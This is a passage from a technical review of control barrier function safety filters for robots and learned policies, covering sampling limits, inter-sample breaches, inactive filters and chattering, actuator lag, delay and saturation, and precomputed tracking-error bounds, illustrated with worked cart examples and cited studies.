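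This limit also appears in simulation. *An Unconditionally Stable First-Order Constraint Solver for Multibody Systems* (2019) simulates a 1 kg mass on a damped spring in steps of 10 microseconds, using the same simple stepping rule. The damping rate times the step is 2 in one run, which is at the edge of stability, and 2.1 in another, which is just beyond it. The paper rejects the rule as unsuitable for the stiffness and damping it needs.

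For a controller with a correction term, the control frequency therefore sets an upper limit on λ, even though the ATACOM theorem implies that λ should be raised. The limit is 100 per second at 50 Hz and 2,000 per second at 1,000 Hz.

### Braking one period late

If the cart's brakes can slow it at 1 m/s² and it approaches the wall at 1 m/s, it needs 50 cm to stop. A continuous controller could start braking exactly 50 cm from the wall and bring the cart to rest just touching it.

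A sampled controller may measure the cart at 50.01 cm from the wall, calculate that it can still stop, and let it roll on. At the next update, 20 ms later, the cart is 48.01 cm away. The controller brakes immediately, but the cart needs 50 cm to stop, so it would come to rest about 2 cm past the wall. The overshoot is at most vT, the distance the cart travels between updates, which is 2 cm at 50 Hz and 1 mm at 1,000 Hz. If the updates are randomly timed relative to the last moment when braking could prevent a collision, the average overshoot is half the maximum.

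The cart is 2 cm short of the distance it needs to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.2 m/s. At 1,000 Hz the shortfall is 20 times smaller, but the impact speed only falls to about 0.045 m/s, because it depends on the square root of the shortfall. Better brakes make the impact harder if the cart relies on them to brake later. A cart that can brake at 4 m/s² may wait until it is 12.5 cm from the wall, and if it then starts one period late, it is still 2 cm short but hits the wall at 0.4 m/s.

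The mistake also happens long before the breach. After the late update, the cart brakes as hard as it can for 0.8 seconds before it reaches the wall. It is still in the safe set at each of the 40 or so updates in that time, but no command at any of them can prevent the breach. The controller would have had to consider, at the update before the late one, where the cart would be by the next update.

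### Safe at both samples

That suggests writing the safety condition in discrete time from the start. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, give the usual form, which with h ≥ 0 as safe reads

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

where x_next is the state at the next update. For the first cart γ corresponds to αT. The run with α = 60 would need γ = 1.2, which the condition forbids, so the 2 cm overshoot cannot happen. If an allowed command exists at every update and the prediction of x_next is exact, the machine is in the safe set at every update.

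The state may be unsafe between updates, because the condition restricts h only at two instants and not along the path between them. A constraint breach on that path is called an inter-sample violation, and it can occur even when the state is safe at both instants.

For example, suppose a cart that can brake at 10 m/s² approaches a wall at 0.5 m/s, with a control period of 0.1 s. At one update it is 1 cm from the wall and brakes fully. At the next update it is again 1 cm away, now moving backwards at 0.5 m/s. Since h is the same at both updates, the discrete-time condition holds for every permitted γ. But halfway through the period the cart has travelled 1.25 cm, which puts it 2.5 mm past the wall, and it spends about 45 ms of the period past the wall. If the wall is solid, the cart hits it at 0.22 m/s.

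With α = 2, the continuous barrier condition limits the cart to 0.02 m/s at 1 cm from the wall, so it would never have allowed the cart to go so fast so close to the wall. A discrete-time condition can permit manoeuvres that the continuous one rules out, and some of these are unsafe.

The path can hide a breach only if h curves upwards over time, falling first and then rising. When a cart moves at constant speed, h is a straight line, and a straight line with both ends above zero never dips below it. If h has an upward acceleration of at most a, the hidden breach is at most

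aT² / 8

With a = 10 m/s², this is 12.5 mm at 10 Hz, 0.5 mm at 50 Hz and about 0.001 mm at 1,000 Hz.

Even at constant speed, the shape of an obstacle can let a robot hit it between two updates and be clear of it at both. At 1 m/s and 50 Hz, a point-sized robot covers 2 cm per period, enough to pass through the middle of a post 1.9 cm thick between updates. This can't happen to a robot that moves in straight lines inside a room without pillars or corners that jut inward, because the line between any two points in such a room stays inside it.

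Researchers disagree about how much breaches between samples matter. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, define safety at the sample times only. They argue that at high sampling rates a breach between samples can be inconsequential and perhaps undetectable, while the usual protections against it make a controller very cautious. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, start from the premise that even a tiny violation may be catastrophic in some systems. Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, control a crane that has to lower a load into a tight opening, and they also chose a condition that covers the whole sampling period.

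The formula aT²/8 supports Taylor and colleagues' claim for a filter that runs at 1,000 Hz, where few sensors would detect the breach between updates, but not for a policy that holds its acceleration command for half a second. At a modest 1 m/s², that policy's breach could reach 3 cm.

Recent work on safe reinforcement learning often proves its results for the control steps and treats the time between them separately. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves its guarantee for the sampled system, then relies on a sufficiently fast control rate and smooth dynamics to extend it to continuous time. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tightens the constraints at the steps and assumes a bound on how far the drones deviate from their reference motion.

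### Holding a command and predicting its result

A controller that plans for the next update can also predict it wrongly. This error differs from holding the command too long, and better software can reduce it.

The simplest prediction is Euler integration, which takes the present rate of change, assumes that it lasts for the whole period, and multiplies it by T:

x_next ≈ x + T (f(x) + g(x) u)

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) shows that putting this prediction into the discrete-time condition and treating h as linear gives the ordinary barrier condition, with α = γ/T. An ordinary safety filter that runs once per period is therefore already a crude one-step predictor.

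In the circle example, one error comes from the controller's prediction and the other from holding the command constant between updates. A controller that moves the point along the tangent predicts that the point will stay on the circle, but at 50 Hz this prediction is wrong by 0.2 mm per period. Euler integration gives the correct position here because the velocity is constant, so the error comes from treating the circle as a straight line. A controller that computed the new distance exactly would aim slightly inwards and return the point to the circle at every update, so no error would accumulate. But the point would still travel in a straight line between updates, and halfway along it would be 0.05 mm inside the circle. No prediction can remove this second error while the command stays constant.

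Which error is dangerous depends on which side of the circle is safe. Following the tangent takes a robot out of a circle it must stay inside, while the inward shortcut is harmless. If the robot must instead stay outside a round obstacle, the shortcut is dangerous and the tangent is harmless.

Euler integration has a worse defect when the commands are accelerations. The distance it predicts for the next period depends only on the current speed, so a filter that uses this prediction cannot distinguish braking from coasting. For example, if a cart approaches a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at 10 m/s² and updates its command every 0.1 s, Euler integration predicts that it will travel 20 cm in the next period whether it brakes or not. Full braking actually shortens the distance to 15 cm.

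Runge–Kutta methods avoid this by evaluating the rate of change at several points within the period. Tan and colleagues show that the command appears in the prediction only if the method's order is at least the constraint's relative degree. For the cart, a second-order method is enough, and it predicts the 15 cm exactly. In general, the one-step error of the common fourth-order method shrinks with the fifth power of T, so halving the period makes the error 32 times smaller, compared with four times for Euler integration. If the equations are too complicated for either method, Tan and colleagues suggest simulating many candidate commands in parallel and choosing one that satisfies the condition.

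Even with a perfect prediction, the system could violate the constraint between updates. Tan and colleagues therefore add a positive buffer to the discrete-time condition, large enough to cover any change in h within one period.

### How far outside the safe set can the machine get?

A sampled controller that cannot always keep h above zero may still limit how far h falls below it. Taylor and colleagues call a controller practically safe if, by sampling fast enough, engineers can keep the state within any chosen distance of the safe set once it has been inside. They prove this for controllers that use approximate predictions, provided that the prediction error in one step shrinks faster than the sampling period.

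To test the theory, they simulated single and double pendulums that had to stay near upright, running each for 10 seconds from hundreds or more starting states. The control periods ranged from 50 to 500 ms for the single pendulum and from 10 to 100 ms for the double one. The greatest distance outside the safe set decreased once the periods were short enough. Since the definition covers only the sample times, the pendulums could have strayed further between them.

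The result of Bahati and colleagues holds at every instant. They start with a controller that satisfies the barrier condition in continuous time and treat its use of an outdated state as a disturbance. If e is the state at the last update minus the current state x, the machine at x is executing a command computed for x + e.

Suppose the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, and each unit of command changes dh/dt by at most G. The outdated command can then make dh/dt lower than it should be by at most LG‖e‖, so

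dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − L G ‖e‖

If the state moves at a speed of at most B, then ‖e‖ cannot exceed BT, since that is as far as the state can get in one period. Now look at a point a little outside the safe set, where h = −d. There the term −α(h) is positive and pushes h back up. If it outweighs the error, h cannot fall any further. With the linear form α(h) = αh, this happens when

d ≥ L G B T / α

A machine that starts in the safe set will then always stay in the slightly larger set h ≥ −d. The d that the theorem requires shrinks as T shrinks, but it reaches zero only if T does.

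The formula resembles the ATACOM bound, which divides a disturbance by a gain, but here raising the gain may not help. For the cart with speed commands, the controller's output is αh, so L equals α and the two cancel. Since G is 1, this leaves d = BT, the distance the cart can cover in one period. With a speed limit of 1 m/s in both directions, that is 2 cm at 50 Hz and 1 mm at 1,000 Hz.

The actual overshoot is smaller than the theorem's bound. With α = 2 the cart never crosses the line, and with α = 60 it goes at most 3.3 mm past. The bound is conservative because the theorem assumes the state always moves away from its last measured value as fast as it can. If the cart has no speed limit and α is 60, the theorem gives no bound at 50 Hz, because a larger set allows higher speeds, which require an even larger set.

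The theorem also needs a controller whose output never jumps, smooth dynamics, and a function h for which a slightly negative value means the state is only slightly outside the safe set. These are mild requirements for a machine with a limited range of motion. But Bahati and colleagues admit that the theorem's constants are difficult to find in practice, so it is more useful for explaining why faster sampling helps than for choosing a sampling period.

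In the paper's simulation, a 1,650 kg car with a target speed of 22 m/s follows another car travelling at 13.9 m/s and must keep a minimum distance that depends on its own speed. When the car started exactly at the minimum distance, the ordinary filter broke the constraint at every sampling frequency tested. With an extra term in the command to push h upwards, the car stayed within the original safe set when sampling was fast enough. This version of the theorem also requires that the command can change h everywhere on the boundary of the safe set.

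## When does a safety filter switch off or chatter?

Many ordinary machines have places on the boundary of the safe set where the command cannot change h. Multiplied out, the barrier condition reads

∇h(x) · f(x) + (∇h(x) · g(x)) u ≥ −α(h(x))

If ∇h · g is zero, the command u drops out of the condition, which then holds either for every command or for none. If it holds, the filter is inactive and passes the policy's raw action, however extreme, and the machine executes it for a whole control period.

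Take a cart on a track that accepts acceleration commands, with a safe set that limits its position p and speed v together:

h = 1 − p² − 2v²

The cart may stand still up to 1 m from the middle of the track, or cross the middle at up to 0.71 m/s. Here ∇h · g is −4v, so every command passes when the cart is at rest. In the middle of the track this is harmless. At the left end, where p = −1, a command of −1 m/s² takes the cart out of the safe set however short the control period is. So does a hard push inwards, because the permitted speed near the end is almost zero. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, derive the value of h after one period for this kind of machine. For the cart it is

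h = T²u − T²(2 + T²/4)u²

which is negative for any u below zero and for any u above about 0.5 m/s².

States close to those where the filter is inactive are also dangerous. With α = 2 per second, the filter allows a cart at p = −0.9 that is drifting outwards at 1 mm/s to accelerate outwards at up to 95 m/s², nearly ten times gravity.

These states are hard to avoid. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, point out that for every direction, a smooth closed surface has a point that faces that way. The cart's command directly changes only v, so it has no effect on h at the two points where the boundary faces purely along p. The same argument applies to any linear machine whose commands act directly on only some of its states, if the safe set is bounded and convex with a smooth boundary. Changing α does not remove these points.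 The cart with speed commands does not have this problem, because its command always changes the distance to the wall.

### A breach at 1,000 updates a second

One misstep at an inactive state is small if the control period is short. At u = −1 m/s², it leaves the cart at h = −0.0012 with T = 20 ms and at h = −0.000003 with T = 1 ms. The filter's corrections cause more trouble than the misstep itself.

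Brunke and colleagues showed this with a model fitted to data from a real quadrotor:

dp/dt = v
dv/dt = −0.09p + 0.10v + 18.09u
h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v²

The policy always commands −0.1, which pushes the system towards negative p. The test started at p = 0.5 and v = −0.1, with α set to 1 per second, and ran the filter every millisecond for 15 seconds. The filtered system still left the safe set, and its command chattered, or switched rapidly, between −3.20 and 2.04.

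They blame the states with v = 0, where the filter is inactive. The model's equations also show why updating the command more often helps so little. At first the filter works. It weakens the opening command from −0.1 to −0.05, and h shrinks smoothly as e^(−t). After about four seconds the system nears the left end of the ellipse, at p = −0.874, and keeps slowing as it approaches. Since ∇h · g is about −145v, a slower system needs a larger change of command for the same effect on h. If the speed is slightly wrong, the filter corrects it at a rate of 0.286/|v| per second, which rises as the system slows. This rate acts like the gain λ in the circle example, so once it exceeds 2/T, the corrections overshoot and grow.

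With T = 1 ms, the chattering starts when |v| falls below 0.00014, about 7.6 seconds into the run. Reducing T to 0.1 ms delays it by only 2.3 seconds, to 9.9 seconds.

Suppose the system is now just outside the left end of the ellipse, with h = −0.001. The filter permits these commands:

| Speed v | Permitted command |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.012 or more |
| −0.0001 | 0.08 or more |
| −0.00001 | 0.70 or more |
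| 0.00001 | −0.68 or less |
| 0.01 | 0.011 or less |

Outside the safe set, the condition requires h to rise. The command affects h only through the speed, so the filter brakes. Braking pushes the system inwards while it is drifting outwards, but pushes it outwards when it has just begun to drift back in.

At v = −0.00001, a command of 0.70 changes the speed by 0.013 in one millisecond, over a thousand times the speed it had to cancel. The system then moves inwards fast enough to meet the condition without correction, so the filter passes the policy's command of −0.1 again. That command brings the speed back to zero within about 7 ms, and the filter switches on again. The large commands can also cause breaches. At the left end, one millisecond at −3.20 takes h from zero to −0.013.

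Such huge corrections arise only outside the safe set. Alyaseen and colleagues show that, for a similar machine, the smallest safe command jumps at the inactive point but stays bounded inside the set. They also construct a machine whose smallest safe command grows without limit even inside the set, and no controller with limited commands can keep that machine safe.

### Three repairs and their costs

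Brunke and colleagues propose three remedies, each of which kept the simulated system inside the safe set it used and stopped the chattering.

One adds a penalty that favours a backup policy wherever the command has little effect on h. The filter then minimises

½‖u − u_nom‖² + r‖u − u_backup‖² / (2‖∇h · g‖²)

where r sets the strength of the penalty. In the simulation r was 1 and the backup command was zero. When the barrier condition does not interfere, the filter then passes 99.5% of the policy's command at a speed of 0.1, 68% at 0.01 and 2% at 0.001.

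This takes almost no extra computation, but the penalty depends on ∇h · g and not on h, so it also suppresses the policy in the middle of the safe set, where there is no danger. Brunke and colleagues warn that the backup policy must lead the machine out of the inactive states, or the backup will stay in control permanently. The backup in their flight tests only holds the hovering thrust and does not do this, so in theory a perfectly still quadrotor would hover forever, whatever the policy commanded.

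Another remedy is to move or rotate the safe set. Turning the ellipse by 30 degrees moved the inactive states onto a tilted line, which the system crossed early in the run, where the policy's command did no harm. The designer has to know the inactive states and how the policy behaves there, and must check that the new h is still a valid barrier function. A rotated ellipse also extends beyond the original. This one allows speeds of up to 0.62 instead of 0.5, so it is unsuitable if 0.5 was the real limit.

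The remaining option is to replace the ellipse with a polygon, using one barrier function for each edge. Along a straight edge ∇h is constant, so in this model ∇h · g is never zero as long as no edge limits position alone. The simulation used seven edges. The polygon has to be convex and excludes part of the original safe set. A closer fit needs more edges and more computation.

The flight tests used a Crazyflie 2.1, a miniature quadrotor, restricted to vertical motion. The filter had to keep the drone off the floor while the policy commanded 5% less thrust than it needed to hover. With the ordinary filter, the drone left its safe set, and the command swung between −14% and +37% of its weight. The penalty kept the drone inside the set and reduced the swing to between −0.16% and +2%. With the rotated ellipse, there were no breaches or chattering. With five straight edges, the drone briefly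 left the smaller set but never left the original one.

The control period in these flights was 0.167 s. Sampling this slow could cause a breach even without inactive states, so the simulation is better evidence that those states matter.

### Two barriers and a maximum control period

In their follow-up, Brunke and colleagues keep the curved barriers, but the new safe set is the lens where two ellipses overlap. For the cart on the track, they centred one ellipse at a speed of −1.27 m/s and the other at 1.33 m/s. Each ellipse is inactive only at its own central speed, and the cart never reaches either speed because the lens only allows speeds from about −0.63 to 0.69 m/s. The lens keeps roughly four fifths of the original safe set's area.

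With a policy that always commanded −1 m/s², the single ellipse led to chattering and breaches even at 10,000 Hz. The lens prevented both.

They also derive an upper bound on the control period. Let L (the controller's sensitivity to the state), G (the command's effect on dh/dt) and B (the state's top speed) be as in the bound by Bahati and colleagues. Let K be the largest change in the state's velocity per unit change in the state, and d the margin by which the filter tightens each barrier. Then

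T ≤ (1/K) ln(1 + αdK / (LGB))

When K is small, this reduces to the earlier bound, solved for T:

T ≤ αd / (LGB)

Chattering makes L very large, because a tiny change in speed can flip the command from 0.70 to −0.68. The permitted T then shrinks towards zero, and Brunke and colleagues found no workable margin for the single ellipse. For the lens at 10,000 Hz, margins of 0.0002 and 0.0007 in h were enough. At 100 Hz, the theorem's margins left some states with no permitted command, but the lens worked about as well without them. The guarantee therefore requires a much higher sampling rate than the simulated cart needed.

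Designing the barriers is the harder part. The method draws random candidates, tests them on many sampled states and keeps the pair with the largest safe set. This search gets more difficult as the number of state variables grows. In a 60 Hz flight test with a five-state model, a quadrotor oscillated and left its safe set with one barrier but stayed inside with two.

### Training with the filter in the loop

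A policy that always commands −0.1 is much simpler than a learned one, but a policy trained without a filter can also keep repeating a rejected command. Training with the filter does not automatically fix this. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe "action aliasing", in which the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. For the cart with speed commands, 10 cm from the wall and with α = 2, commands of 0.3 and 3 m/s both come out as 0.2 m/s. Both receive the same reward, so training does not favour the smaller command. This is risky if the filter can go inactive, because the larger command could then reach the motors unchanged. The usual remedy is a reward penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

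Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared the two approaches on a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. In simulation the figure extended slightly beyond the position limits, so good tracking and safety conflicted. Their filter uses a model to look for a sequence of commands that ends in a known safe region. It has no barrier function, so the results concern chattering and not inactive barriers. All policies flew with the filter, except in the column that gives the return (total reward) without it:

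| Training | Return, simulation | Return without filter | Command variation, simulation | Command variation, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 237 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per breach | 199 | 207 | 3.2 | 144 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 200 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 154 |

Training with the filter gave the best return and cut the share of training steps with a breach from 83% to 0.2%. But training with a simple penalty for breaches and no filter reduced chattering just as well, and gave the smoothest flight on the real drone. The penalty seems to matter more for chattering than the filter does. Without the filter, every policy broke the limits in simulation.

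Navigation tests by Yang and colleagues, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts, support this. After training with the filter but no safety reward, the robot succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, worse than the 51.4% of a policy trained with neither. With the filter off, training with the safety reward alone gave 91.9%, and training with both gave 92.7%. Almost all of the safety the policy itself learned therefore came from the reward.

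When the filter stays on, training with it can greatly improve performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots competed to reach each other's end of a field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, caused a collision or stepped out of bounds. Policies trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90%. Adding the same filter to policies trained without it raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a second game, between an attacker and a defender, adding the filter to one such policy reduced its win rate from 68% to 46% without making it safer.

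In theory, filtering need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy in a filtered environment, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable breach and changes no others. A barrier filter that goes inactive at the boundary does not meet this assumption. The theorem also concerns only reward, so it rules out chattering only if chattering lowers the reward. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its policy through a filter, but acknowledges that its theoretical result does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because the filter is a learned approximation.

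Policies that learn from human demonstrations have a related problem, since a filter's correction can push the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) therefore only slows the robot along its planned path, and reports a 51% higher task success rate in simulation than with a barrier filter. However, a robot that can only slow down cannot finish its task if an obstacle permanently blocks the path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) lets the filter divert the robot, and trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths to prepare it for these diversions.

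## How does tracking error turn a safe command into an unsafe motion?

So far the cart has moved at exactly the speed the filter allowed. A real cart does not, because its motors take time to change its speed (lag), their force is limited (saturation), and commands may take effect late (delay). Each of these effects can carry a machine out of the safe set even though every command satisfies the barrier condition. In the cart examples below, the filter updates continuously, so sampling has no effect.

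### Lag, saturation and delay

A cart with lag closes the gap between its actual speed v and the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the gap:

τ dv/dt = v_cmd − v

After a sudden change of command, the cart completes 63% of the change in one time constant, τ, and 95% in 3τ.

Suppose the policy wants to drive into the wall, so the filter commands αh, the highest speed that the barrier condition permits at distance h. Since v = −h′, the motion follows

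τh″ + h′ + αh = 0

A weight on a damped spring obeys the same equation, with the wall as the spring's resting point and α as its stiffness. If the spring is weak, the weight creeps up to the resting point, and if it is stiff, the weight swings through. The dividing line is

α ≤ 1/(4τ)

Below this limit, a cart that starts from rest never passes the wall. With τ = 50 ms, the limit is 5 per second. At α = 20, a cart that starts 10 cm away reaches the wall after 0.12 s, moving at 0.6 m/s, and overshoots it by 1.6 cm, 16% of its initial distance. Without lag, it would never reach the wall at any α.

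Lag does no harm while the cart is speeding up, but it becomes a problem when the permitted speed falls faster than the cart can slow down. A cart that approaches the wall at cruising speed therefore does worse than one that starts from rest. At 1 m/s and α = 20, the filter first intervenes 5 cm from the wall, and the cart ends up past the wall by 1.5 cm, or 30% of that distance.

Delay is different, because for a time D the machine does not respond to the new command at all. The cart's speed now depends on where it was a moment ago:

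h′(t) = −αh(t − D)

A cart that starts from rest stays on the safe side if αD is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For a 50 ms delay, this allows α up to 7.4 per second, slightly more than for a 50 ms lag. Above the limit, however, delay soon becomes much worse. The table gives the distance by which the cart passes the wall, as a share of its initial distance:

| α (per second) | 50 ms lag | 50 ms delay |
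|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 16% | 50% |
| 40 | 31% | 150%, then growing swings |

A single measurement may not distinguish lag from delay. If the commanded position moves at a steady speed, a machine with a 50 ms lag and one with a 50 ms delay both end up following it 50 ms late. The xArm5 in *Self-Building Labs* ran 65 to 95 ms late in one of its control modes. The limit on α is between 2.6 and 3.8 per second if that was lag, and between 3.9 and 5.7 per second if it was delay.

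Saturation depends on force rather than time. Suppose the cart responds immediately but can brake at only 1 m/s², and α is 4 per second. The filter lets it cruise at 1 m/s until it is 25 cm from the wall and only then asks for less. The cart needs 50 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.71 m/s with its brakes fully on. If a is the strongest braking available, the cart is safe only at cruising speeds of up to

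v ≤ 2a/α

which here is 0.5 m/s. A faster tracking loop makes no difference to this limit. The air hockey arm met another form of saturation when its tracking controller truncated the joint velocities and so changed the direction of motion.

The lag equation does not include such limits. In the example with α = 20 and a 10 cm start, it gives a peak deceleration of 12 m/s², which is greater than gravitational acceleration and more than most wheeled robots can manage. The 16% overshoot therefore applies only to a cart with very good brakes.

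### How an error in motion becomes a breach

Engineers usually deal with these effects by adding a buffer, but Kolathaya and Ames (2018) pointed out in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* that there was no established way to calculate its size. They mentioned lane-keeping robots that crossed narrow lane boundaries after small sensing errors, and quadrotors that collided because of sensing and actuation delays.

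Their answer is a weaker promise called input-to-state safety. The machine may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and shrinks to zero with it. Suppose the disturbance can make h fall faster than the barrier condition allows by at most δ:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

By the same reasoning that Bahati and colleagues apply to outdated commands, the machine then stays in the slightly larger set

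h ≥ −δ/α

The ATACOM disturbance theorem has the same form, with its gain λ in place of α.

Raising α would shrink the breach, but lag limits how large α can be. A cart with a 50 ms lag can use α = 5 at most without overshooting. At that value, a steady excess of 5 cm/s still takes the cart 1 cm past the wall.

A controller that is safe without disturbances does not automatically have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

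dx/dt = −x + x²u

where x must stay at or below 2. With no command at all, x simply decays, so u = 0 is a safe controller. Now let a constant disturbance of 1 enter alongside the command. From x = 2, the state moves outwards, ever faster, and reaches infinity in about 0.7 seconds. The disturbance enters multiplied by x², so it grows stronger the further the state has strayed.

Their remedy is to add the term ∇h · g to the command. This pushes h upwards, and it pushes hardest where the command, and therefore a disturbance that enters with it, has the most effect on h. In the example the extra term is −x². For any disturbance of size d, the condition then becomes

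dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − d²/4

and x can never exceed 2.25 when d is 1. Designers can multiply the extra term by a factor ε, which divides the d²/4 by ε. In a simulated arm with one rotating and one sliding joint, larger values of ε kept the sliding joint closer to its 2 m limit under a constant disturbance. The push acts even when there is no disturbance, so a large ε keeps the machine away from states that are perfectly safe.

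The input-to-state safety theorem can bound the breach caused by tracking error only if an engineer knows how large that error can get. With a 50 ms lag, α = 20 and a 10 cm start, the cart's speed exceeds its command by up to 0.6 m/s. The theorem then bounds the breach at 3 cm, while the actual breach is 1.6 cm. But the 0.6 m/s comes from solving the lag equation, which already gives the exact breach.

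### Filtering the velocity and trusting the tracking controller

Many robots come with a good velocity controller whose inner workings the user does not know. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, asked when it is enough to filter the velocity and leave the rest to that controller. Their filter ignores mass, torque and friction. It picks a safe velocity v_s that satisfies

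∇h · v_s ≥ −αh

and sends it to the tracking controller. The theorem assumes that the difference between the actual and the safe velocity shrinks exponentially at a rate λ or faster, and that the slope of h is bounded. If λ is greater than α, and the machine starts far enough inside the safe set for its initial velocity error, it never leaves the set.

The cart shows why. Let e be the amount by which its speed exceeds the safe speed, with e₀ its value at the start and h₀ the initial distance. Then dh/dt = −αh − e, and if e decays at the rate λ, the solution is

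h(t) = (h₀ − e₀/(λ − α)) e^(−αt) + (e₀/(λ − α)) e^(−λt)

If λ exceeds α, neither term becomes negative as long as h₀ is at least e₀/(λ − α), so the cart never reaches the wall. With λ = 20 and α = 5, a cart 10 cm from the wall can start with an excess speed of up to 1.5 m/s and stay safe. If λ is smaller than α, the excess speed decays more slowly than the remaining distance, and any initial excess eventually takes the cart past the wall.

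This seems to contradict the lag equation. A cart with τ = 50 ms corrects its speed at a rate of 20 per second, so the theorem would appear to allow α up to 20, whereas the lag equation sets the limit at 5. The explanation is that the safe speed itself keeps falling as the cart approaches the wall. A cart with simple lag obeys

de/dt = −e/τ + αv

and the last term continually creates new error. The error therefore does not decay exponentially, so the theorem does not apply.

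Molnar and colleagues prove that a controller of this kind provides only input-to-state safety. To provide the full guarantee, the controller must anticipate how the safe velocity will change and compensate for the robot's inertia, its gravity load and the forces that arise from its own motion. This requires the detailed model that the method was meant to avoid, although only the tracking controller needs it, not the filter.

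In their first simulation, a point robot with directly controlled acceleration had to get round two obstacles, using a tracking controller equivalent to a lag of 1 second. It stayed clear at α = 0.1 and 0.2 but broke the constraint at 0.5 and 1. The rule λ > α would have allowed 0.5, whereas the limit of 1/(4τ), here 0.25, separates the safe runs from the unsafe ones.

They also ran the filter on two real robots, with the positions of the obstacles known in advance. A custom racing drone received safe velocities by radio from a desktop computer and tracked them with an ordinary on-board flight controller. State estimation and control ran at 400 Hz. A four-legged Unitree A1 tracked its commands with a walking controller at 1,000 Hz, first side-stepping round the obstacles and then, with a different velocity model, turning. The experiments mainly had to show that the same filter could work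 on machines with very different dynamics, and both robots reached their goals without entering the forbidden regions.

These runs were not close to the limit. All of them used α = 0.2 per second, so a robot 1 m from an obstacle could approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s. By the lag formula, this setting allows a time constant of up to 1.25 seconds, and a racing drone responds far faster. Molnar and colleagues did not tune α for performance and note that a higher value might have worked. They suggest raising α gradually from zero to find the highest usable value. This is sensible, but it finds the limit by bringing the robot closer to breaking the constraint.

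### Precomputing the worst tracking error

*FaSTrack* (Fast and Safe Tracking) accounts for saturation from the start. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced it for robots that must plan quickly in unfamiliar surroundings, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended it. The planner uses a very simple model of the robot, such as a point that can change its velocity instantly. The real robot follows that point with some error. If the engineer knows the largest possible error in advance, the planner can enlarge every obstacle by that amount and otherwise ignore the robot's dynamics.

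To find the largest tracking error, Chen and colleagues treat tracking as a chase in which the robot pursues the planned point. They assume the worst case, where the point's motion, within the limits of its model, and the wind both increase the error as much as possible. For every state of the robot relative to the point, they compute the robot's best response. This gives them an error bound that holds for every plan and a tracking controller that achieves it. The robot must use this controller whenever the error reaches the bound, but can use any other controller the rest of the time.

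The cart offers a version that can be solved by hand. Let the planned point move at up to 1 m/s and reverse instantly, while the cart can speed up or slow down at 1 m/s². If the cart were level with the point when it reversed, it would be 2 m away before it had matched the new velocity. The best it can do is to trail 1 m behind. After a reversal it is then 1 m from the point on the other side. In general the bound is

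v_p²/a

where v_p is the point's top speed and a the cart's acceleration limit. Planning at half the speed cuts the bound to 25 cm.

In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, a car with five state variables followed a planned car that moved at 0.1 length units per second. The bound on its tracking error was 0.065 units, and the error stayed below 0.05. A quadrotor with ten state variables followed a point that moved at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. Its bound was about 0.9 m, and the error stayed within that in a simulation where the wind always blew in the worst direction. With that bound, the planner cannot route the quadrotor through a gap narrower than about 1.8 m.

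Much of this conservatism comes from assuming that the planned point always moves to escape the system tracking it, which a sensible planner never makes it do. The assumption is useful with a learned policy, though, because the bound then doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. It holds from the start of training, provided that the policy's commands stay within the simple model's speed limits.

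The computation is also slow, taking about 23 hours for the car and 12 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor was feasible only because its equations split into three independent parts with at most four variables each. Chen and colleagues describe five variables as the practical limit for the method they used. If the planned point can outrun the robot, there is no fixed bound on the tracking error, and the computation instead gives a bound that grows over time and holds for a limited period.

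The guarantee assumes that the detailed model is correct, that the wind stays within its stated limit, and that the robot detects each obstacle early enough and switches to the special controller exactly when the error reaches the bound. Chen and colleagues leave the effects of sampling to other methods, so a digital version needs an extra margin for the time between updates.

### Predicting the state when a command takes effect

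A known delay does not have to require any extra safety margin. If a command takes 50 ms to act, the filter can predict the machine's state 50 ms ahead and check the command against that state. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) does this for a controller with a fixed control period and a delay of a whole number of periods.

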